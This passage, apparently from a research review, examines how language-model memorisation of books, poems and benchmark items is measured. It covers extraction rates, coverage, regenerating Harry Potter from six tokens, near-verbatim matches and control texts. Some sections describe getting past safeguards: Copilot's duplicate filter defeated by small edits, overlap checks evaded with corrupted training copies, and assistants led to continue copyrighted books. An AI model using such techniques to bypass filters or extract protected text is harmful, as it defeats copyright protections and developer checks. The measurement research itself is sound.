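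In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with text from other books and took the cue from the original text that remained. The table shows how well the largest model continued from a 500-token cue. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score over the next 500 tokens, and unrelated texts score about 0.18. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real continuation, and a perfect score is 1.

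| Training condition | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original opening, seen 128 times | 0.965 | 1.01 |
| Replaced opening, seen 128 times | 0.181 | 3.64 |
| Replaced opening, seen once | 0.176 | 82.2 |

The 128 exposures to the displaced text had a large effect on perplexity, although overlap showed no memory of the text. The average probability per token (a geometric mean, and the inverse of perplexity) rose from about 0.01 to 0.27. This is still far too low for a 50-token target to count as extracted under Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' threshold. Xu and colleagues used only greedy decoding, but sampling would also have been very unlikely to produce the text.

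The effect puts last lines at a further disadvantage, because a poem's first line may open a document but its last line almost never does. The effect is probably weaker for famous poems, which appear at different positions on many pages, whereas in Xu and colleagues' experiments a passage kept the same position every time the model saw it. Recent models have continued Shakespeare's sonnets from single lines, which also suggests that they don't need to start at the top.

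### What a failure from the last line can mean

A model that can't give the line before "So long lives this, and this gives life to thee" may not have memorised Sonnet 18. It may instead have memorised the poem only in the forward direction, or be unable to identify the poem from that line and then recite it until it reaches the answer.

A forward test can separate these cases. The tester gives the model "So long as men can breathe or eyes can see" and asks for the next line, or gives the first line and asks for the whole poem. If the model succeeds, its failure on the backward question is not evidence that the poem is missing from its weights. A tester with access to token probabilities can also check whether the last line is much more probable after the line before it than after other lines from the poem.

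A correct answer to the backward question is strong evidence of memory, despite the hints from the rhyme and the repeated "So long". If the model reasoned first, it may have recited the poem forwards to find the line, so the tester should report whether reasoning was on.

A model can often name a work from its last line without recalling anything in reverse, because the title may come after that line in the training text. A website that quotes the closing couplet may print "William Shakespeare, Sonnet 18" underneath, and an essay may quote the line and then discuss the sonnet by name. The poem's form is even easier to name, because a model can often guess it from the style of the line. A tester who has only a last line should therefore ask for the title first, then ask the model to recite that poem from the beginning.

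## Continuing a book from a short passage

The standard test of verbatim memorisation gives a model a passage from a text and checks whether it writes the words that come next. Researchers can estimate how much of a book a model has memorised, and which parts, by repeating the test throughout the book. The amount varies enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, although its training data included both.

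The score also depends heavily on the testing method. In one comparison, the original method found about a quarter of the memorised passages that a newer one found.

### One attempt and an exact match

Later tests have followed the method Carlini and colleagues used in 2022. They gave GPT-Neo models, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the opening of a training passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested about 500,000 passages, chosen so that heavily repeated text was as well represented as text with few copies.

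The share of passages a model completed rose steadily with its size, by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Better guessing can't explain much of this, because the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different data completed about 6%. Recall also rose with the number of copies in the training data and with the length of the cue.

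These percentages are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because most passages have few copies in the training data. In a random sample, the largest model completed only 7% of passages, even when given 950 tokens as a cue.

The exact-match rule also gives no credit for partial memory. One cue ended partway through a quotation, with the words "A new idea is first". The largest model finished the quotation and credited William James, as the training text did. The next largest began correctly with "condemned as ridiculous, and then dismissed as trivial", but then gave a different ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. It scored zero, as a model that had never seen the quotation would.

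### Copies, model size and the length of the cue

Carlini and colleagues did not control how often each passage appeared in the training data, and the passages with many copies might also have been easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed that problem by randomly choosing which passages to insert into the training data and how often, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

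The larger models memorised passages after fewer copies. For a given number of copies, models trained on more text memorised the passages less well, so the number of copies matters relative to the amount of other training text. Timing also matters, since a smaller model trained on the passages only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end.

When the number of copies in the training data was the same, the 1-billion-parameter models memorised passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models did only slightly better on the popular ones. If this also holds for larger models, they remember famous books mainly because the training data contains more copies of them.

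Size and repetition also reinforce each other. The largest model that Xu and colleagues trained continued 248 of 500 passages perfectly for 8,000 tokens after 128 exposures, but only 131 after 64 exposures and 46 after 32. After 128 exposures, the 3-billion-parameter model continued three passages and the smallest model none.

A longer cue usually helps, but when the cue came from the very start of a training passage, Xu and colleagues' smaller models did worse as the cue got longer. A short cue may therefore be enough at the beginning of a text.

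### Counting several attempts

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with p, the probability of success on one attempt. Rearranging the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen overall chance of success, P:

n ≥ log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

Pythia had a probability of p = 0.162 per attempt of producing the passage that greedy decoding missed. A user needs 14 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of seeing it, since log(0.1) ÷ log(0.838) ≈ 13.03. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

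| Probability on one attempt | Chance within 10 attempts | Chance within 100 attempts | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,302 |

Hayes and colleagues checked these calculations by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with the formula.

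They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of the emails from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, the figure levelled off at 16.07%.

Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user is likely to see. It extracted 1.3% of the emails from the smaller Pythia 2.8B. A user who sampled from the model would need more than 17 attempts per email to find that many with at least an even chance of success on each.

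The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B appeared to have memorised more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less when Hayes and colleagues compared the two at the same number of attempts and the same chance of success.

### Sliding the test along a whole book

A tester can learn little about any particular book from an average over random passages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data, but it could still have memorised much more of some individual books.

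Cooper and colleagues therefore tested books one at a time. They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, used the first 50 as the cue and the next 50 as the target, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the target. They repeated this every ten characters until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They tested 200 books, half of them chosen at random, on 14 models.

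They report coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie inside at least one target whose probability is above a chosen threshold. A 50-token target has roughly 200 characters, so most characters fall inside about 20 targets, and a character counts as covered if any one of these is above the threshold. Coverage is therefore good at finding memorised text, but high coverage doesn't mean a model can recite the book in one go.

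The table shows coverage in per cent at three cut-offs. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
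| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

For 43% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B has at least a 50% chance of continuing the text word for word from a suitable 50-token cue. At the study's usual cut-off of a 0.1% chance, the figure rises to about 96% of the book. That cut-off is conservative, because Cooper and colleagues later found, by comparison with unseen books, that far lower probabilities can be evidence of memorisation.

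*Harry Potter* is an exception, as most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, even for Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3.1 70B also covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* by Paulo Coelho, one of the books chosen at random. Two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered only 3.9% and 5.8% of it.

Among Llama models of similar size, the newer ones usually memorised more. This is surprising because Llama 3.1 trained on about ten times as much text as Llama 1, and *Hubble* suggests that more training text should weaken a model's memory of any one book. Llama 3.1's training data may have contained more copies of these books, but the coverage figures can't confirm that.

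Some of the scores are low because the cue was short. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token cues and nearly 80% with 800-token cues, so the shorter cues missed most of what it had memorised of the novel. But longer cues don't recover everything. Parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the cut-off at every cue length, although the model had memorised most of the book.

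### Regenerating Harry Potter from its opening words

High coverage means that a model can reproduce a book in pieces if someone gives it the text before each piece. Cooper and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce a book by continuing from its own output. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the first chapter, and it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

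The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and the software added each batch to the cue for the next. When the cue reached 3,000 tokens, the software began dropping the oldest text. From then on, the opening words were gone and the model continued almost entirely from its own output.

A model can keep continuing a book because each passage it recalls correctly is the right cue for the next one. The cue also gets longer with each passage, which usually makes the next one easier to recall. The first few steps are probably the hardest because the model has only a few words as a cue, but the opening of the book is also the best place to start.

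The model must also recover from small mistakes. *Harry Potter* has about 77,000 words, so generating it takes around 2,000 steps. If each step had a 1 in 100 chance of making the model lose the text permanently, its chance of reaching the end would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The model did make mistakes, and occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph, but it returned to the text afterward. This is plausible because one missing line changes little of a 3,000-token cue.

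Cooper and colleagues helped the model in two ways. First, they used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once (here, eight) and keeps those with the highest total probability. Beam search can therefore keep the correct continuation even when its next token is only the second most likely, which is where greedy decoding went wrong on the Pythia passage. Second, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, the software inserted the next chapter number, such as "CHAPTER THREE", and had the model continue from there.

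The similarity between the output and the book was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues calculated this from long runs of matching words, after standardising the ellipses and removing the marks for italics. Most of the remaining differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Beam search involves no random choices, so the same settings should give the same text each time.

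This result is much stronger than high coverage, but it applies to one book and one model. A chain through *The Alchemist* would soon reach a passage that the model can't continue, and might never get to the memorised passages beyond it.

Some assistants can also continue a book at length. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the opening of the same Harry Potter book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued it when asked, and their output contained 76.8% and 70.3% of the book, respectively, in long, nearly exact passages. The study also showed that models that decline to recite a book can still hold long passages of it. It tested other books too, and most of its experiments recovered 10% or less of the book.

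### Text that is almost the same

The 0.992 score allows for small differences, but a test that requires every token to match would fail any passage with an extra space. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that an exact check can easily miss memorised text. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. It still produced a standard software licence, because one garbled word and a few changed capitals were enough to get past the filter.

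They then built a stricter filter for the GPT-Neo models. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token run that was common in the training data, the filter removed that token and the model had to choose another. The output then contained no exact copies of those runs, but some of it was still very close to the original. The models changed the spelling or punctuation, or wrote "&" instead of "and", and then continued the memorised text. Because one changed token breaks the run, the filter may not have to remove another token for the next ten.

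Accepting small differences is simple when there is only one output to check. Calculating the probability that a model produces any acceptable version is much harder, because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token target has more than a trillion versions with up to two tokens changed.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the probability that a model will produce a close version of the target passage without checking every such version. Their method keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and ends with up to 800 complete continuations and their exact probabilities. It discards any that are more than five token edits from the target and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound on the true probability,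 because the search may have missed other close versions.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact target. A slightly different version was more likely, at 14.8%, and greedy decoding produced that one. The close versions that the search found had a combined probability of 71.6%, so a user would get the passage or something very near it about five times as often as the exact passage alone.

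The next table shows how this changes the overall count. It gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, could continue from a 50-token cue. The second row uses the 0.1% cut-off, and its figures are minimums.

| Method | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

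Allowing small edits raises the rate more than using probabilities does, and doing both gives about four times the original rate. The rate stayed close to zero for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser rule was not just counting any plausible text as a match.

The effect was also large for whole books. Under the looser rule, Llama 2 70B could produce 4,324 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and the exact-match test missed 1,606 of them, or 37%. For 1,289 of those, the probability of an exact match was zero. This can happen because the test samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and a token in the target may fall outside them. In one case, the model had a 77.7% chance of writing a passage with "money— that" where the book has "money—that".

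The differences Cooper and colleagues describe were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor wording, possibly because the training data contained several editions. For most purposes, a reader would consider these the same text, although five edits could also change a name or reverse the meaning of a sentence. A test of exact wording should report the two scores side by side.

### Titles, opening lines and passages from the middle

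A title usually contains none of the book's text, so a model that recites the book from its title has linked the title to the wording. This is the strongest evidence that an ordinary reader could get the text without already having it. But a request by title normally tests only the opening, and failure is weak evidence about whether the model can recall the rest of the book. The model may not have linked the title to the text, or it may have learned to decline such requests in post-training.

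Prompting with an opening line avoids the first of these problems because the model starts inside the text. If the model keeps going, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*, a prompt of a few words can produce a whole book. If it stops after a paragraph, the tester can't tell whether it has memorised any later passages. Famous openings also appear in many articles and lists of quotations, so a model might continue one for a sentence or two without having seen the rest of the book.

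Prompting with passages from the middle of a book shows which parts a model has memorised, because each test is independent and a gap in one chapter doesn't hide memorised text in the next. Such passages are therefore the best cues for estimating how much of the book the model holds. The results are much weaker evidence that someone could obtain the book from the model, since the tester needs a copy to supply the cues. This difference may matter in court, where what a model contains and how easily someone can extract it can be separate questions.

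A correct continuation from the middle of a book doesn't prove that the model trained on the whole book either. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations with many copies online. Long stretches of memorised text between the famous lines would be much better evidence that a model trained on the novel itself.

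## Telling memory from prediction with texts the model never saw

A model that continues a passage word for word may have memorised it, or the wording may be easy to predict. Testers can tell these apart by running the same test on control texts, which resemble the passage but appeared too late to be in the model's training data. If the model does nearly as well on the controls, its success on the original is weak evidence of memory.

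Controls matter most for short targets. When researchers asked a model for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages, its results on newer articles suggested that about a quarter of its apparent memorisation was prediction. With 50 tokens, the share was at most 5%.

### Completing passages that researchers had deleted

Models can complete some passages even after researchers delete them from the training data, which seems to weaken completion as evidence of memory. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every page and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages.

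They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

Near-duplicates seem to explain most of these completions. The researchers picked a few of the surviving passages at random, searched the original training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. Two of the passages come from a genealogy site and use almost identical wording, one about the origins of the English Ragsdale family and the other about those of the Irish McSweeney family. After the Ragsdale passage is deleted, a model can still learn the wording from other pages and take the surname from the cue.

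A stricter filter deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. It removed about 31% of the training data, and the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of the passages it completed were patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

### Gaming a definition based on shared word runs

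These results depend on what counts as being "in" the training data. Developers usually check for shared runs of text. OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, and Meta looked for eight matching tokens for Llama 3.

Liu and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately evade any such rule. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and trained existing models further on them.

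One kind of damage replaced some tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy. Another randomly changed the case of letters. The opening of Sonnet 18 might become "sHaLL i cOMpaRe tHEe", which a person can still read but a tokenizer splits into quite different tokens.

Both methods worked well. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced one of the texts word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Cutting a text into short chunks and surrounding them with random tokens was much less effective.

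Together these copies contain the whole text, but a search for long shared runs would find nothing in them. The experiment therefore shows that the search rule is unreliable, not that a model can produce a news article without having learned it from somewhere.

### Running the same test on control texts

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that when a model produces a training text, that alone never shows memorisation. The tester must also know how often the same procedure produces comparable texts from outside the training data.

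Their simplest example is a large-scale version of the "Repeat after me" prompt. They told the post-trained version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, to copy the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries. The model copied 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later passages. A tester who had tried only the training passages might have wrongly taken the 70.1% as evidence of memorisation.

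The same thing can happen with a procedure that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. They searched for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a model produce a target, and counted the target as memorised if the string was shorter than the target. With a slightly relaxed version of the method, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

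They then tried a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. A 22-token prompt containing several of the remark's words produced all 23 tokens of it, so it passed too. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test is poor evidence that it did.

### The conformal p-value

The "repeat" example needs no statistics because the two rates are almost equal. For less obvious cases, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which ranks a passage's score among the scores of the controls. The score can be the target's generation probability. With N controls, the p-value is:

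p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

The table shows the result for a passage with 99 controls.

| Controls scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 70 | 71/100 = 0.71 |

Suppose the model has never seen the passage and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls. The passage is then one of 100 similar unseen texts, so its chance of having the highest score is 1 in 100. A tester who claims memorisation only when p is 0.01 or less will therefore be wrong about at most 1% of unseen passages.

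The last row is roughly what the "repeat" instruction would give. If the model copied the passage correctly, it would also copy about 70 of the 99 controls, and the resulting p-value of 0.71 would not support a claim of recall. The tester doesn't need a special rule against such prompts, because anything that makes all texts easier to produce raises the controls' scores too.

The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 99 controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 controls. The error rate also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect up to about ten false positives.

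A high p-value doesn't rule out that the model has memorised the passage. The p-value is also not the probability that the passage is unmemorised, because that probability depends on how many such passages the model has memorised.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues used 10,000 Wikipedia passages to measure how much target length matters. Half came from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and half from entries dated 2024. They gave the base model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or the next 50.

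| Target | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The false-positive floor is the conformal p-value of a passage that the model reproduced. Greedy decoding either reproduces a passage or fails to, so the floor is the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by 5,001. The model reproduced 91 controls at 10 tokens, which gives a floor of 1.8%, and one at 50 tokens, which gives 0.04%. The control reproduced at 50 tokens included text from before the training cut-off, so 0.04% is probably too high.

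The controls show that memory accounts for only part of the 7.54%, but they can't show which of the 377 reproduced passages the model had memorised. A short target might be the end of a common phrase or the rest of a name already in the cue, which the model could complete without having memorised the passage. New articles contain plenty of both.

The gap between the two rates is 5.70 percentage points for ten-token targets and 0.70 for 50-token targets. The shorter targets therefore still seem to reveal more memorisation, but this comparison allows far more false positives for them. The researchers used generation probabilities to hold both lengths to the same false-positive rate, about 0.1%, by setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score among the 5,000 controls.

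For ten-token targets, that threshold was a probability of 0.95, because the model gave a very high probability to a few endings it had never seen. For 50-token targets, it was about 0.000009. Subtracting the false-positive rate left 2.64% of training passages identified as memorised with the longer targets and 1.06% with the shorter ones. Longer targets are harder to reproduce, but they separate memory from prediction much better.

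### Whole books and later books by the same author

For individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared a book in Llama 3.1's training data with one the same author published after the training cut-off. They ran the sliding 50-token test along both books with Llama 3.1 70B. They then took the highest probability of any target in the later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used that as the threshold for the earlier book.

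| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of the earlier book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The thresholds look very small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A target reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.38, which is high for prediction but much lower than recitation would give. No 50-token target in *The Secret of Secrets* was more predictable than that, apart from quotations of older text.

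Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* had almost the same scores as his later book, and only one target rose above the threshold. The method therefore doesn't flag every older novel, and a book's presence in the training data doesn't mean that the model has memorised it.

The evidence is weakest for passages just above a threshold. One control book is a small sample of an author's writing, and another might have contained a more predictable passage. This comparison also has no false-positive rate, because the targets within a book overlap and are not independent. But raising the threshold 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it, so most of the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

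The thresholds can't simply carry over to another model. For Ta-Nehisi Coates's two books, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a threshold of 10⁻³⁶, a trillion times lower than the 70B model's.

### Memorised but out of practical reach

Most of the memorised text in *The Da Vinci Code* would be almost impossible to get by sampling. A passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt to have at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. Only 12.3% of the book met that standard word for word, or 18.7% with up to five token edits allowed.

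A passage at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance of success, which at 1,000 attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Its probability is too high to explain by prediction, so the passage is memorised, but nobody will see it by prompting the model repeatedly.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if its probability is higher than that of the controls and a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to produce it. The figure of 100,000 attempts is only an example, and it applies to each passage, so testing a whole book this way would take a great deal of computation.

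Beam search is an alternative to random sampling for getting text out of a model. A beam search that used about as much computation as 20 attempts per passage recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably not have produced.

### Quotations in a control text

A book published after the training cut-off can still contain old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and includes lines from *The Hunger Games*. Llama had very likely memorised the poem, so leaving those quotations in the control could raise the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorisation of the earlier book.

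Cooper and colleagues examined the highest-scoring passages in each later book and used Claude to search the web for earlier sources. A person checked every match before removing it, because deleting a passage that was new but predictable would make the threshold too low.

The earlier books still contained the quotations, so the 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* may include passages that the model learned from other sources.

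Quotations also affected the Wikipedia experiment, where twelve of the 5,000 later passages contained older text. The highest-scoring control set the strictest threshold, and removing those twelve passages raised the estimated memorisation rate at that threshold from 0.44% to 3.06% for 50-token targets.

Old text in the controls makes a tester miss real memorisation. Badly matched controls can cause the opposite error. If the controls are harder to predict than the text under test, the threshold is too low and the tester mistakes ordinary prediction for memory.

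### A single missing name

*Speak, Memory*, the 2023 study of books known to ChatGPT and GPT-4, used a single word as the target. Chang and colleagues took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction, hid the only name in each, which belonged to a character, and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, a man and his family take seed-yams, hoes and machetes to the farm after heavy rain, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

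GPT-4 was given 100 passages from each book and supplied the right name in 98 from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 from the first Harry Potter novel and 62 from *Pride and Prejudice*.

Cooper and colleagues list the study among those that used short targets without matched controls, though it did have baselines. One of its researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right. Always answering "Mary" was correct 0.6% of the time, and BERT, an older language model, scored close to zero on nearly every book.

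These baselines show that the names are hard to guess, but not how often GPT-4 would guess them in a novel it had never seen, because BERT is a much weaker model and a person has read far fewer books. Chang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's wrong answers were disproportionately the names of characters from books it recalled well. GPT-4 might therefore get a few answers right by accident in a new novel with a heroine called Alice.

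Such accidents can't explain the highest scores. GPT-4 averaged only 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the US and UK, and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. These averages suggest that it rarely guesses a name correctly in a book it doesn't know, although the books are not proper controls because GPT-4 may have trained on some of them. A score of 76% is far above these averages, but a score of 4% or 5% would be hard to interpret.

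The bigger problem is that a model can give the correct name without having memorised the passage. GPT-4 could answer "Okonkwo" even if its training data included only study guides to *Things Fall Apart* and not the novel, provided it recognised the setting. Once it recognises *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "Alice" is an excellent guess for almost any gap. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can identify a book, which is structural recall, but much weaker evidence that it has memorised the wording.

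A new sequel with familiar characters could serve as a control to help separate memory of a text from knowledge of its characters, because the model may know the characters but can't have memorised the text. If the model still supplied most of the names, knowledge of the characters would be enough to explain a high score.

### Short matches added up over a whole book

Short matches can also add up to a large percentage of a whole book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training on other books. In a September 2026 critique, Cooper argues that the study can't support this figure.

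The models received a detailed plot summary of each excerpt and wrote 100 versions of the excerpt. For a book with 300 excerpts, that makes 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book. A word in the book counted as reproduced if it was part of any five-word sequence that also appeared in any output. If a matching phrase occurred six times in the book, all six occurrences counted.

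The summaries could also supply some of the wording. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still build a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. The dispute is over how much of the 85–90% comes from short matches that any capable model might produce. The critique can't settle this either, because nobody had run the procedure on a book published after the models were trained. If such a book scored 60%, the 85–90% would be much weaker evidence of memorisation than if it scored 5%. The five-word rule used to check which poems GPT-4 had memorised hadn't been tested on unseen texts either.

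### A control for Sonnet 18

Sonnet 18 has no perfect control because there will be no new Shakespeare sonnets to compare it with. Cooper and colleagues discuss the same problem with the Sherlock Holmes stories. They suggest comparing such a text with a broader group, such as other mysteries or general English prose that the model never saw, and stating clearly what the comparison was.

For Sonnet 18, using sonnets that living poets wrote after the model's training ended might set the threshold too low. They share its form, but most would use modern vocabulary and many would have a looser metre, so they might be harder for a model to predict than an unknown sonnet by Shakespeare.

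Imitations in Elizabethan English would be a closer match. If the poet borrowed Shakespeare's phrases, the imitation would be easier to predict, but this would raise the threshold and make the test less likely to mistake prediction for recall. The best match would be sonnets from Shakespeare's time that survive only in manuscript and have never been online, but there may be too few of them, since a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 controls.

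None of these choices fully justifies the conformal test, which assumes that the text and its controls come from the same source. With 99 modern sonnets as controls, a p-value of 0.01 would mean only that Sonnet 18 scored higher than all of them, and the 1% error rate would not apply.

A large gap can still be strong evidence of recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given the first line of each poem assigns a probability of 0.8 to the next 50 tokens of Sonnet 18, but at most 10⁻¹⁵ to the next 50 tokens of any of the modern sonnets used as controls. Elizabethan English is very unlikely to be predictable enough to explain that difference. If the highest probability for a control were 0.1, the choice of controls would matter a great deal.

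A tester could also train one model with Sonnet 18 and another without it, then compare the probabilities they give to the same lines. This avoids the need for another poem in Shakespeare's style, but the tester has to pay for the training and remove every edition, quotation and misquotation of the sonnet from the second model's data. The experiment with deleted web pages shows how easy it is to miss copies.

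### What is left of the challenge

Cooper and colleagues object that the deleted web passages don't properly count as unseen texts, because near-duplicates remained in the training data. A model that completes a passage after training on a nearly identical one is still using memory. They also argue that if one test fails, that can't discredit others that use suitable controls.

The first objection is convincing, and the retraining results support it. Deleting exact copies stopped the new model from completing about 60% of the passages, and deleting anything with a five-token overlap raised that to about 99%. Almost all the completions therefore seem to have depended on training text that overlapped with the passages. The stricter filter also removed nearly a third of the data, which may have weakened the model in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

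The two groups disagree less about the facts than this criticism suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves reported the near-duplicates, and they found no completions that went beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a pattern. Their main claim, which still holds, was that a completion doesn't prove that a particular run of words was in the training data.

A developer who deletes a text from the training data and retrains can't assume that the model will no longer produce it. Developers may also correctly report that the training data has no long overlaps with a test, even though the model has learned the test from altered copies.

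The damaged copies are also a problem for Cooper and colleagues' definition, which counts a text as part of the training data if a close enough version was there. In their experiments, "close enough" meant at most five token edits in 50. A copy with half its tokens replaced is far outside that limit, yet a model trained on enough such copies can recite the original. A well-controlled test would correctly show that the model had stored the text, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that an intact copy was in the training data.

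## Finishing test questions from their opening words

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Many benchmarks are on the web, so their questions can end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for contamination, a tester gives a model the opening of a question and sees whether it writes the rest.

In the clearest case, a maths model from Alibaba finished more than half the problems in a popular benchmark word for word, but none of those in a newer one. This is strong evidence that the model had seen the older problems, but weaker evidence that it gets its answers from memory, because a model can recall a question and still have to solve it.

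### Naming the dataset in the prompt

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of seven datasets, they randomly drew ten items from the training portion and ten from the test or validation portion. They gave the model the first part of each item twice, once with a prompt that named the dataset and asked for an exact copy of the rest, and once with a prompt that asked only for a suitable continuation. They counted a portion as contaminated if the outputs from the first prompt were significantly closer to the original text than those from the second.

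The first part of one item in WNLI, a set of sentence pairs, describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 reproduced the second part exactly: "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning.

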